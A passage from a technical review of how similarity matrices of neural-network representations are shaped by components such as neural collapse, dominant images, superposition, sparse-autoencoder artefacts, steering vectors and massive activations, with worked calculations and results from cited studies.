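Papyan and colleagues linked collapse to better generalisation. Between the point of near-zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, with the larger drop from 65.0% to 62.4%. Accuracy and collapse both changed with further training, so the comparison can't show that one caused the other.

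Later work suggests that the link between neural collapse and generalization is weak. When Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW to Adam while keeping total weight decay constant, most collapse measures improved smoothly, but validation accuracy hardly changed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data coincided with worse performance on test data or new tasks.

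That paper also found that the collapse on training images does not carry over to test images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. At the same layer, the similarity matrix can therefore have a much smaller diagonal component for training images than for test images. This may help explain why *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that neither the activations of deep networks nor recordings from visual cortex support full collapse.

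### Next words as classes

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token that could come next. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) tested for collapse in 230 small models trained on simple children's stories. A perfect simplex of K classes needs K−1 dimensions, which was impossible here because the vocabulary had 29,233 tokens and the widest model had 1,024 entries per vector. In larger models and with more training, the spread within classes shrank and the class means became more evenly spread over the sphere, but the classifier's weights never lined up with those means.

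Wu and Papyan measured how unequal the angles were by dividing the standard deviation of the cosines by their average. This ratio rose with scale, but the rise is hard to interpret because the average was falling towards zero, which can raise the ratio even while the angles become more equal.

Abrahao examined 14 larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and divided the variance of activations near the last layer into three parts. In all but one model, differences between ten broad categories of next token accounted for 4–12%, and differences between tokens in the same category for 4–13%. The remaining 79–91% was variation among contexts with the same next token. If the centred vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine between two such contexts is only about 0.1 to 0.2. A heatmap sorted by next token would therefore show much fainter blocks than the solid ones of an image classifier.

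The difference arises because an image usually has one right label, so the last layer can discard everything else about it, while a context has many possible continuations. "She opened the" and "He drank the" can both be followed by "last", but the model should give "door" very different probabilities in the two cases. Abrahao proves that when the right choice between two tokens depends on context, the activations must have at least a certain amount of spread. The bound held for all 286 token pairs tested, but the median spread was 21 times the bound. So the theorem explains why collapse can't be complete, but it is much less useful for predicting how far from complete it is.

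The timing also differs. In image classifiers, the classes tighten at the end of training, whereas in the Pythia language models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7%, and then partly recovered in four of six models.

### Blocks in comparisons between layers

Researchers found the other traced component in tables that compare layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets, a family of image classifiers with skip connections, at many widths and depths and computed CKA between all pairs of layers within each network. In the wide and deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had very similar representations, which formed a large bright square on the heatmap. Narrower networks also developed the square when they had less training data, so its appearance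 depends on the network's size relative to its data.

The scores came from the debiased form of CKA, so the sample-size bias described earlier can't have produced the square. It came from a single component. If the centred Gram matrices of two layers have eigenvalues λᵢ and λ′ⱼ with eigenvectors uᵢ and vⱼ, ordinary CKA equals

Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼλ′ⱼ²).

Because the eigenvalues are multiplied together, a strong component contributes far more to the CKA score than its share of the variance. Suppose two layers have the same first component, which explains 80% of the variance in each, and the other 20% is spread evenly over 100 components that are entirely unrelated between the layers. The score is then 0.64/0.6404, or 0.999. In the networks with a bright square, the first component explained most of the variance in the layers within the square and stayed nearly the same from layer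 to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it before computing CKA, the square almost disappeared.

Language models may have something similar. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the first component hardly changes between neighbouring layers, and the first three components together largely account for how CKA varies with depth.

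Every ResNet training run produced a bright square, but the layers inside it were very different from those of another run with the same architecture and data. This made the component puzzling, because its consistency across layers suggested that it carried information about the images, while the disagreement between runs suggested that it was an accident of training.

### The dominant images

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, solved the puzzle by measuring how much of the component each test image contained. Most images contained little of it, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images were the same throughout the layers of the square, and they looked alike. They all had blue backgrounds in one run of a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and white backgrounds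 in another. In networks trained on microscope images of tissue, the dominant images shared features such as clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

Nguyen and colleagues then left out the images with the largest values and recomputed the heatmaps, without changing the networks. Leaving out the top 10% erased the square in all three runs they examined, and in one of them the top 1% was enough. The square therefore depended on a small part of the test set, although it had seemed to describe the whole network.

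To test whether colour was responsible, they made artificial images by copying the top-left pixel of a dominant image over the whole frame. In the network that responded to blue backgrounds, a plain blue image produced even longer activation vectors than the photograph it came from, while a plain white image produced much shorter ones. The network that responded to white showed the reverse, and plain green had little effect on either. These results are much stronger evidence for the role of colour than the resemblance among the photographs, which might also have shared a subject, such as aeroplanes in blue skies.

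The dominant images have a large influence partly because their vectors are long, which affects ordinary CKA but not cosines. For example, if 2 of 128 images have vectors that are 20 times as long as the rest and point in a direction of their own, those two images contribute 86% of the sum of the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. In a cosine similarity matrix, they contribute 2/128 of the sum, or 1.6%.

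Nguyen and colleagues plotted cosine matrices for such batches too. The dominant images formed a separate block, with high cosines between them and low cosines with the other images. The other images were also similar to one another. The block contained 14 of 128 images in a wide network and 2 in the 164-layer network. Scaling vectors to length one thus shrinks this component but does not remove it. A group of two would be easy to miss on an unsorted heatmap.

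The component appears early in training. In one 110-layer network, it began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps. The outline of the square barely changed after epoch 20 of 300, but the dominant images kept changing long after that. The component can therefore stay strong throughout training while the property behind it changes.

### Training without the dominant component

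If background colour causes the component, making colour less reliable during training should weaken it. Nguyen and colleagues randomly dropped colour channels and varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the training images, and the squares faded.

They also penalized the first component directly. At each training step they estimated its share of the variance in a layer, and added a penalty to the loss whenever that share exceeded 20%. This eliminated the squares without reducing accuracy. The table shows some of the results.

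| Training data | Depth and width of network | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers, normal width | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers, normal width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers, normal width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.5% | 81.1% |

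The penalty did better in all 14 comparisons that Nguyen and colleagues report, though by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on the full CIFAR-10. The gains may not be due to the loss of the dominant component. Nguyen and colleagues warn that any such change to training can have other effects, and they also tuned the penalty's strength. It is safer to conclude that these networks didn't need a dominant component to classify well. They may still represent background colour, but less strongly.

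Pretraining, very small batches and a form of regularisation called Shake-Shake each weakened the squares too. Pretraining, Shake-Shake and the penalty also made separate training runs more similar, as expected if the dominant images had been causing the differences between them.

### Labels and backgrounds

Both components reflect real properties of the images. The collapsed part of L reflects the labels the network was trained to predict. A classifier has to separate these labels somehow, though good accuracy doesn't require equal angles between class means or a vanishing spread within classes. The dominant images share a property the network wasn't trained to report, and it could classify images without the strong component they produced.

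Neither case supports the common practice of using agreement between training runs to test whether a component is real. Class blocks should recur in every run because every run has the same labels. A component for blue backgrounds fails this test, and averaging similarity matrices over many runs would obscure it, but the plain blue images show that it tracks a definite property of the input in the network that has it.

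## Tests where the features are known, and similarity among learned feature directions

In an artificial model we can choose the features ourselves and see whether they end up in L or D, whereas in a trained network researchers find a component and then try to work out what it represents.

### A thousand rare features and a common one

Suppose a network has 1,000 rare features and one common feature, all with orthogonal directions, in a 1,001-dimensional activation space. Each input contains the common feature with strength 2 and ten randomly chosen rare features, each with strength 1, and there is no noise.

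Every vector then has squared length 4 + 10 = 14. Two inputs share 10 × 10/1,000 = 0.1 rare features on average, so their average cosine is 4.1/14 = 0.293. The common feature contributes 4/14 = 0.286 of this. About 90% of pairs share no rare feature, so their cosine is 0.286. Another 9% share one, which raises the cosine to 5/14 = 0.357.

With 300 inputs, S has one eigenvalue of about 89, and the corresponding direction in activation space has a cosine of 0.98 with the common feature. The other eigenvalues are below about 1.8, which is roughly the largest eigenvalue expected from independent noise of the same size. Someone who counted only the eigenvalues above that level would find one clear component and treat the rest as noise.

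If L consists of that component, D is about 0.71 for every input. It contains everything that distinguishes one input from another, and none of it is noise. (An exact split would leave at most about 0.5 in D, because L would also have to reproduce the small overlaps between inputs.)

The result changes with the number of inputs and the number of rare features they draw on.

| Rare features | Inputs | Inputs containing each rare feature | Average cosine | Top eigenvalue | Other nonzero eigenvalues |
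|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.286 | 86 | 299, averaging 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 3 | 0.293 | 89 | 299, averaging 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.293 | 2,929 | 999, averaging 7.1 |
| 50 | 300 | 60 | 0.429 | 129 | 49, averaging 3.5 |

With 10,000 inputs there are more vectors than dimensions, so an exact split has D = 0. The rare features are now in L instead of D, although the network is the same. With only 50 rare features, 300 inputs are enough to cause this.

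We can also make a single rare feature more frequent and keep the rest unchanged. With 300 inputs, a feature that occurs in 5% of them produces a second eigenvalue of about 2.1, only slightly larger than the ones below it. The eigenvalue is about 2.9 at 10% and about 6 at 50%. Beyond 50% it falls, and a feature that occurs in every input merges with the common feature.

So L favours features that are strong and shared by many of the chosen inputs. This is weak evidence of how much the network relies on them, since the ten rare features could determine the network's entire output while the common feature had no effect on it.

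### More features than dimensions

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a model small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n feature values, each zero with some probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The model compresses x to m numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so WᵀW is the Gram matrix of the feature directions.

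The first experiment used 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, WᵀW had ones on the diagonal for the five most important features and zeros everywhere else. As the features became rarer, the model represented more than five of them, at first by putting pairs in opposite directions (antipodal pairs). When only one feature of a pair is active, the other's reconstruction is negative before the ReLU, which sets it to zero. The reconstruction fails only when both are active at once, which seldom happens if features are rare.

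Three equally important features in two dimensions form an equilateral triangle, a small case of the simplex formed by the class means of a collapsed image classifier. As with those class means, the Gram matrix looks like a diagonal matrix plus a constant matrix, although no feature has a component of its own.

With stronger compression, the matrix can look even more like the identity. The Gram matrix of n unit vectors in m dimensions has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which sum to n, so their squares sum to at least n²/m. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 10,000. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum, and the diagonal contributes only 1,000. The 999,000 off-diagonal entries must contribute at least 9,000, so their root-mean-square cosine is at least about 0.095. A matrix near this bound would appear on a heatmap as a bright diagonal on an almost empty background,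 even though its rank is only 100. A bright diagonal is therefore not evidence that each feature has its own dimension.

Superposition also makes the similarities between inputs noisier. If the 1,000 rare features in our model had random directions in 100 dimensions, pairs of inputs with no rare feature in common would have cosines spread by about 0.07 around 0.286. Sharing a rare feature raises the cosine by about the same amount, so we could no longer tell from one cosine whether two inputs share one.

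Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, propose using eigenvalues to find groups of features that interfere with one another. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The Gram matrix has two blocks. Shuffling its rows and columns hides the blocks but doesn't change the eigenvalues, which are 1.5 twice, 2 once and 0 twice. The eigenspace for 1.5 is the triangle's plane, and the one for 2 is the heads-tails axis. This works because the two groups have different nonzero eigenvalues. Two separate triangles would give 1.5 four times, and the eigenvalues alone could not separate them, though sorting the features by cosine still would.

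### Features that occur together

In the simplest of these models, features occur independently, but the dependence among real features can add a low-rank component to their Gram matrix.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of model on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The features were therefore known but had realistic correlations. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

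Their explanation is that overlap can help when features occur together. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same text, similar directions let the presence of one strengthen the reconstruction of the other, which is usually correct. Overlap also needs smaller weights, which explains why weight decay brings the clusters back. Giving n features unit-length directions takes a total squared weight of n, whereas projecting them onto the m leading components takes only m.

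The months of the year formed a circle in the trained model. Prieto and colleagues also got a circle from PCA on the word counts themselves, before any training. The similar circles that researchers have found in language models may therefore only reflect which months people mention together, rather than show that the model has learned how the calendar works.

A smaller experiment used 12 features with circular correlations and varied the model's number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 they were orthogonal. The same data can therefore give a smooth low-rank Gram matrix or an exact identity matrix, depending on how many dimensions the model has.

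Elhage and colleagues had found, by contrast, that models usually gave correlated features orthogonal directions, and gave them similar directions only when there were too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments the features were correlated only in small groups, so a few components could not capture most of the variance.

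Correlations in the inputs also make the arrangement of feature directions more reproducible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small models for each kind of input and compared their tables of cosines between class directions. The average correlation between two models' tables was 0.17 to 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, but 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes. Without correlations in the inputs, chance during training mostly determines which features end up close together.

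### Directions that sparse autoencoders learn

Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction's weight is called a latent and is zero for most inputs. As in the earlier six-input example, this sparsity picks out particular directions.

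The SAE can also create similarity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested SAEs on five orthogonal features, each active in 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents per input recovered all five directions exactly. With an average of 1.8, the directions for the other four features each picked up some of the first. When the first feature tended to be absent whenever the others were present, those four directions picked up a negative amount of it.

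In both cases the four learned directions resemble one another. If each is its own feature plus a times the first feature, the cosine between any two is

a²/(1 + a²),

or 0.2 for both a = 0.5 and a = −0.5. Their similarity matrix is then the equicorrelation matrix of the five-vector example, with a rank-one background that the SAE has produced from orthogonal features.

Mixing the features lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE limited to five latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore select the wrong directions.

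Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine between dictionary directions to check the number of active latents. On the artificial data, it was lowest when that number was correct. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 directions on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The average cosine rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and SAEs with close to 200 were also best at detecting labelled concepts. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents, so the similarity among their directions may be partly an artefact of that setting. The minimum is sometimes broad, and the check is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

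The size of the dictionary also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. When a direction in the larger dictionary had a cosine above 0.5 with one in the smaller, the cosine was a good predictor of how similarly the two latents activated (R² = 0.87). But 657 directions in the larger dictionary had no close match. For one of these, the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had cosines of about 0.3. The best of 768 random directions would reach only about 0.11, so a direction without a close match may still be related to the smaller dictionary.

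Some of this follows from the training objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that an optimal sparse dictionary must meet, including that no feature can be active only when another is. Such a dictionary therefore can't have one latent for text in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and another for letters in base64, and must split the broad feature into narrower ones. The narrower directions presumably still share whatever the network uses to represent base64, and would form a block in the similarity matrix. The absence of a single base64 latent is not evidence that the network lacks the broader feature.

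### Features active on many tokens

In the known-feature model, L contained the feature that every input shared. Researchers can use SAEs to look for such features in real models, because some SAE latents are active on a large fraction of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the densest latents come in antipodal pairs. SAE latents usually can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions around its average needs one latent for increases and another for decreases, unless a single latent measures it from the bottom of its range. That single latent would be large almost all the time. If the quantity is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the average total activation is about 3 when measured from three standard deviations below the mean, and 0.8 with a pair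 centred on the mean. Many SAEs penalise total activation, and the penalty is smaller for the pair. Dorrell likewise explains such pairs as a property of the objective, using data that vary along one line. Two dense latents with a cosine near −1 therefore probably represent one direction in the network, which counting latents would count twice.

The directions of the dense latents seem to come from the model, although their pairing may come from the SAE. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the subspace is real, though the true features could be different directions within it.

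They identified several kinds of dense latent. Some track the distance from the start of the text, a paragraph or a sentence, as we would expect from Song and Zhong's positional component. Others separate content words, such as nouns and verbs, from function words. Still others affect how uncertain the model's prediction is, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Together, these kinds account for fewer than half of the dense latents.

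One antipodal pair matched most of the first principal component, with a cosine above 0.75, but had no obvious meaning. The other dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five components. This is a reason for caution when interpreting eigenvectors, which often mix features. It also shows that a feature active on many tokens need not lie in the largest components, since its strength and how much it varies also matter.

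### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually compute it by averaging the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that don't. Tables of cosines between steering vectors are increasingly common, and the way the vectors are computed has a large effect on the cosines.

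Suppose the average activations for two behaviours and for a neutral set differ from some central point by equal amounts in orthogonal directions. If we form steering vectors by subtracting the neutral average from each behaviour's average, the two vectors share the neutral set's contribution, and their cosine is 0.5. If we instead subtract the average over K such behaviours, the cosine between any two steering vectors is −1/(K−1). Unrelated behaviours can therefore show a strong common component or none, depending on what we subtract.

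Four studies from 2026 illustrate the range of results. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* made difference-of-means vectors for several kinds of cue that can sway a model's answer. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* made one vector for each of three tools, which run code, search, or ask the user a question. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* used pairs of texts describing opposite behaviours to find directions for 385 personality traits. *The Assistant Axis* averaged activations for each of several hundred roles that models played, then subtracted the average over roles.

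| Study | Vectors | Similarity or components |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* | Cues, all at one middle layer; three models | Mean cosine 0.71 to 0.88 |
| *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* | 3 tools; five models | Cosines 0.32 to 0.64 |
| *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* | 385 traits | First two components hold 37% and 22% of the variance |
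| *The Assistant Axis* | 377 to 463 roles, centred | 4 to 19 components hold 70% of the variance |

The cue vectors have by far the strongest common component, but this depends on taking them all from the same layer. In Gemma-3 12B, when each vector came from the layer where it worked best, three of them had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, and the fourth did not align with the rest.

*Controlling Tool Use* concludes that the three tools have largely distinct signatures, because few neurons are among the top 10% by size in all three vectors. These shared neurons make up 4.2% to 6.8% of the neurons that are in the top 10% for any of the tools, which is more than ten times the roughly 0.4% expected from random choices. The cosines between the vectors, 0.32 to 0.64, are also far above what unrelated directions would give in a space this large. The vectors seem to share quite a lot, though a few neurons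 that are large in every activation could account for some of it.

The two main trait components in *Implicit Personality Representations* seem to describe competence and warmth. Centring the trait directions would be risky because their signs are arbitrary. Reversing "warm–cold" to "cold–warm" doesn't change the eigenvalues of the uncentred matrix, but it changes the average vector and therefore those of the centred matrix.

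The components of the role vectors explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations from ordinary chat responses, so a few directions can describe the differences between roles well and still miss most of the variance. The components were nearly the same in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B when both processed the same responses, so they probably come from pretraining or from the responses themselves.

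The similarity between directions can depend more on how they are estimated than on the behaviour they represent. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) estimated directions for the Big Five personality traits both by regression on trait scores and by finding the directions of greatest variance. The regression directions overlapped little between traits. The greatest-variance directions aligned across traits but appeared to carry no information about them, so their cosine similarity matrix would have a strong common component that is apparently unrelated to personality.

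### Separating shared behaviour from shared data

Two steering vectors built from the same speakers, prompts or topics will be similar partly because of that shared material. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured this effect for emotion directions in a speech model. The cosines were high when the directions for every emotion came from recordings of the same ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when each direction was built from five of the speakers and compared with directions built from the other five.

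This design also gives a scale for reading the cosines. The direction for anger had a cosine of only 0.65 with itself across the two groups of speakers, and 0.60 with surprise. Happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. If surprise has a similar cosine with itself, the underlying directions for anger and happiness are both almost identical to the one for surprise, with cosines above 0.9 after allowing for differences between speakers, although 0.60 would look like a moderate similarity without the self-comparison. Sadness was much more distinct, since its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than with any other emotion.

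A common component can also appear when researchers measure activations along steering vectors. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) projected the changes in a model's activations during training onto seven trait directions. The first component of the projected changes explained 37% to 78% of their variance, depending on the model. But if the seven directions had pairwise cosines of 0.5, the first component would explain (1 + 6 × 0.5)/7 = 57% of the variance even for random changes. The study therefore repeats the analysis with the correlations between traits removed, and with random changes of the same size, which are both sensible controls for any analysis of this kind.

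### Similar directions, different effects

Two vectors with a high cosine can still have different effects. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared vectors for five reasoning behaviours, including backtracking and expressing uncertainty. The directions overlapped, but steering with them had different effects. *PERSONA* (2026) describes its personality vectors as approximately orthogonal, yet "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.60. Adding the "nervous" vector mainly made the model more nervous, with a smaller effect on carelessness.

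Two vectors with a low cosine can still have similar effects. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using seven types of prompt for each. Vectors for the same behaviour but from different prompt types had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. No prompt type was clearly better than the rest, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one were usually easy to steer with the others. This agreement was weaker for individual questions, so the vectors were not fully interchangeable.

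Noise doesn't explain these low cosines. For two of the prompt types, ten pairs of examples gave nearly the same vector as the full dataset, with cosines typically above 0.95. But vectors from different prompt types without a filled-in answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44. A direction can therefore be very stable across repeated measurements with one kind of prompt and still be specific to that kind of prompt.

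### Eight hundred orthogonal vectors

The most extreme example comes from a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a language model with 2,048 dimensions. The researcher began with a vector that made the model answer requests with Python code when added at layer 8. An optimiser then searched for a vector orthogonal to the first that produced the same activations at layer 16. The researcher repeated this search many times, each time requiring the new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of the resulting vectors still made the model write code. Their cosine similarity matrix is the identity, so it gives no sign of their shared effect.

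Two orthogonal vectors can have the same effect. Let w be the direction that affects later layers, and let u be a perpendicular vector of equal length that has no effect on them. Then w + u and w − u are orthogonal, but both add the same w. One reply to the experiment proposed this sort of explanation, in which each vector has a cosine of about 0.3 with a single "true" code direction.

Another reply pointed out that far too few orthogonal vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction. The squared cosines of orthogonal vectors with any one direction sum to at most 1, so the limit is 11 vectors. If 800 orthogonal vectors have equal cosines with it, each cosine is at most about 0.035.

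The explanation could still hold if a small component along the true direction is enough. The first vector had length 7 and the later ones about 20. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along the true direction, and the first vector would need a cosine of only 0.1 to match that. This would also explain why later vectors stopped working when the researcher tested them at length 7, since their component would then be only 0.25.

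But adding the average of 20 of the vectors made the model refuse the request. The explanation predicts that the model would still produce code, because averaging should preserve the 0.7 the vectors have in common while shrinking everything else. One reply noted that the average of 20 orthogonal vectors is much shorter than each of them, about 4.5 instead of 20. When the researcher scaled averages back up, the model produced code again. So the vectors seem to share something, but their effect isn't simply proportional to the amount of one direction they contain. Layer normalisation, which another reply mentioned, could be one reason, because it makes the effect of an added vector depend on the length of the total.

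The vectors might also be artificial inputs that exploit the later layers without resembling anything the model normally produces. Their unusual length is consistent with this explanation, although the search didn't penalise length. The vectors worked on a range of prompts, which is some evidence against it. The researcher suggested checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present when the model writes code without steering, but did not report doing so.

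## Removing a component to test what it does

A similarity matrix computed at one layer doesn't show whether later layers use a component. Suppose two networks have identical activations at that layer, but the next layer of the first network multiplies the top component by zero. Their similarity matrices are identical, but deleting the component would change only the second network's output. To tell the networks apart, we have to change the component and measure the effect on the output.

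In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues used a linear map to join the lower layers of one trained image classifier to the upper layers of another. When they chose the map that minimised the squared error between the two sets of activations, accuracy collapsed at several layers. A map trained on the classification task did much better, and in a ResNet-20 it came close to the original accuracy. They also restricted the map to a few dimensions and found that the size of a principal component did not correspond directly to how much useful information it contained.

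Researchers use "removing a component" for two operations. The first is to subtract the component from collected activation vectors and recompute the cosines. This changes only the similarity measure, so it can show how the cosines depended on the component. The second is to remove the component from the activations while the model is running and measure the effect on its output, which can show how later layers use the component.

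### Removing the mean and the top components

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied word2vec and GloVe, two sets of word vectors that predate transformers and give each word the same vector in every context. The average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. They subtracted this average from every vector and computed the principal components of the result. They then removed the top three of the 300 components from the word2vec vectors and the top two from the GloVe vectors. Researchers usually do the opposite, keeping the large components and discarding the small ones.

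The table shows the scores before and after removing the component. For the similarity tasks, a score is the correlation with human ratings, times 100. For analogies, it is the percentage correct.

| Task | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, average of seven datasets | 60.7 → 61.7 | 59.4 → 61.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 60.9 → 61.5 | 49.2 → 56.8 |
| Word analogies | 72.9 → 73.4 | 76.9 → 77.2 |

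Analogy scores hardly changed, probably because solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels much of what the vectors share. GloVe's score on RG65, the oldest of the word-similarity datasets, fell from 77.0 to 74.4, although Mu and Viswanath describe the gains as consistent. In text classification, the processed vectors did better in 33 of 40 comparisons and worse in seven, by up to 2.2 points. Those comparisons are biased towards the processed vectors, because Mu and Viswanath tried removing different numbers of components and reported the best result.

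The removed components tracked how common a word is, so they were not noise. The gains from removing them show that word frequency interferes with measuring similarity of meaning. Someone studying how the vectors represent frequency would want to keep these components.

### A few coordinates can dominate the cosine

A cosine is a sum over the coordinates of two vectors, so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated these contributions for four transformers with 768 coordinates each. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of an average cosine of 0.98.

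A dominant coordinate, like the rogue dimensions in speech models, may only raise every cosine, or it may also determine which pairs are most alike if its value varies widely. Timkey and van Schijndel checked for the second effect by deleting the dominant coordinates and correlating the new cosines with the old ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones after one coordinate was deleted. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 23% after three were deleted.

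They then standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity improved in nearly every layer, and the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. Earlier work had concluded that last layers lose much of this information. (Unlike the cosine, standardising depends on which axes we use for activation space, because it treats each neuron separately.)

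The other remedies were less reliable. Subtracting the mean did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it leaves each coordinate's variance unchanged. Removing the top seven components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and removing a different number worked little better for GPT-2.

In more recent models, centring can remove the shared direction without revealing similarity of meaning. Shravan centred the input embeddings of six models and looked up the nearest neighbours of common words. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, rather than related words such as "running", "runner" or "ran".

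Discarding small components can do more damage. Holmström and colleagues compared two scores for how far a model's languages overlap. The first used only enough leading components to hold 98% of the variance, and it was 0.03 for both the multilingual XGLM-4.5B and the mainly English OPT-6.7B. The second, the nearest-neighbour score described earlier, used all directions and was 0.44 for XGLM and 0.15 for OPT. XGLM was much better at applying English training to other languages. Across 21 models, the second score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with this ability.

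A more even spread of directions does not always improve the model itself. Holmström and colleagues cite work in which making the spread less even during fine-tuning improved performance.

### Massive activations

Timkey and van Schijndel also set one coordinate at a time to zero in the models' last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. So a component can account for most of S even when the output hardly depends on it.

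Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few large numbers can also be indispensable. They call an activation (one entry of one token's vector) massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. A short sentence has about 40,000 activations in a layer, of which at most four are massive. The massive ones appear after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median size was about 0.2.

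Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these few numbers once, at the layer where they first appear, then let the model run as normal. The table shows perplexity on WikiText, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests, where guessing would give about 40%.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
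|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the numbers to their mean erases every difference between texts in their values, and the models performed as well as before. So the values carry essentially no content that the model uses, but the model still can't work without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as biases, meaning constants that the network adds whatever the input. (Their positions do depend on the text, because they mark the first full stop, and this intervention leaves the positions alone.)

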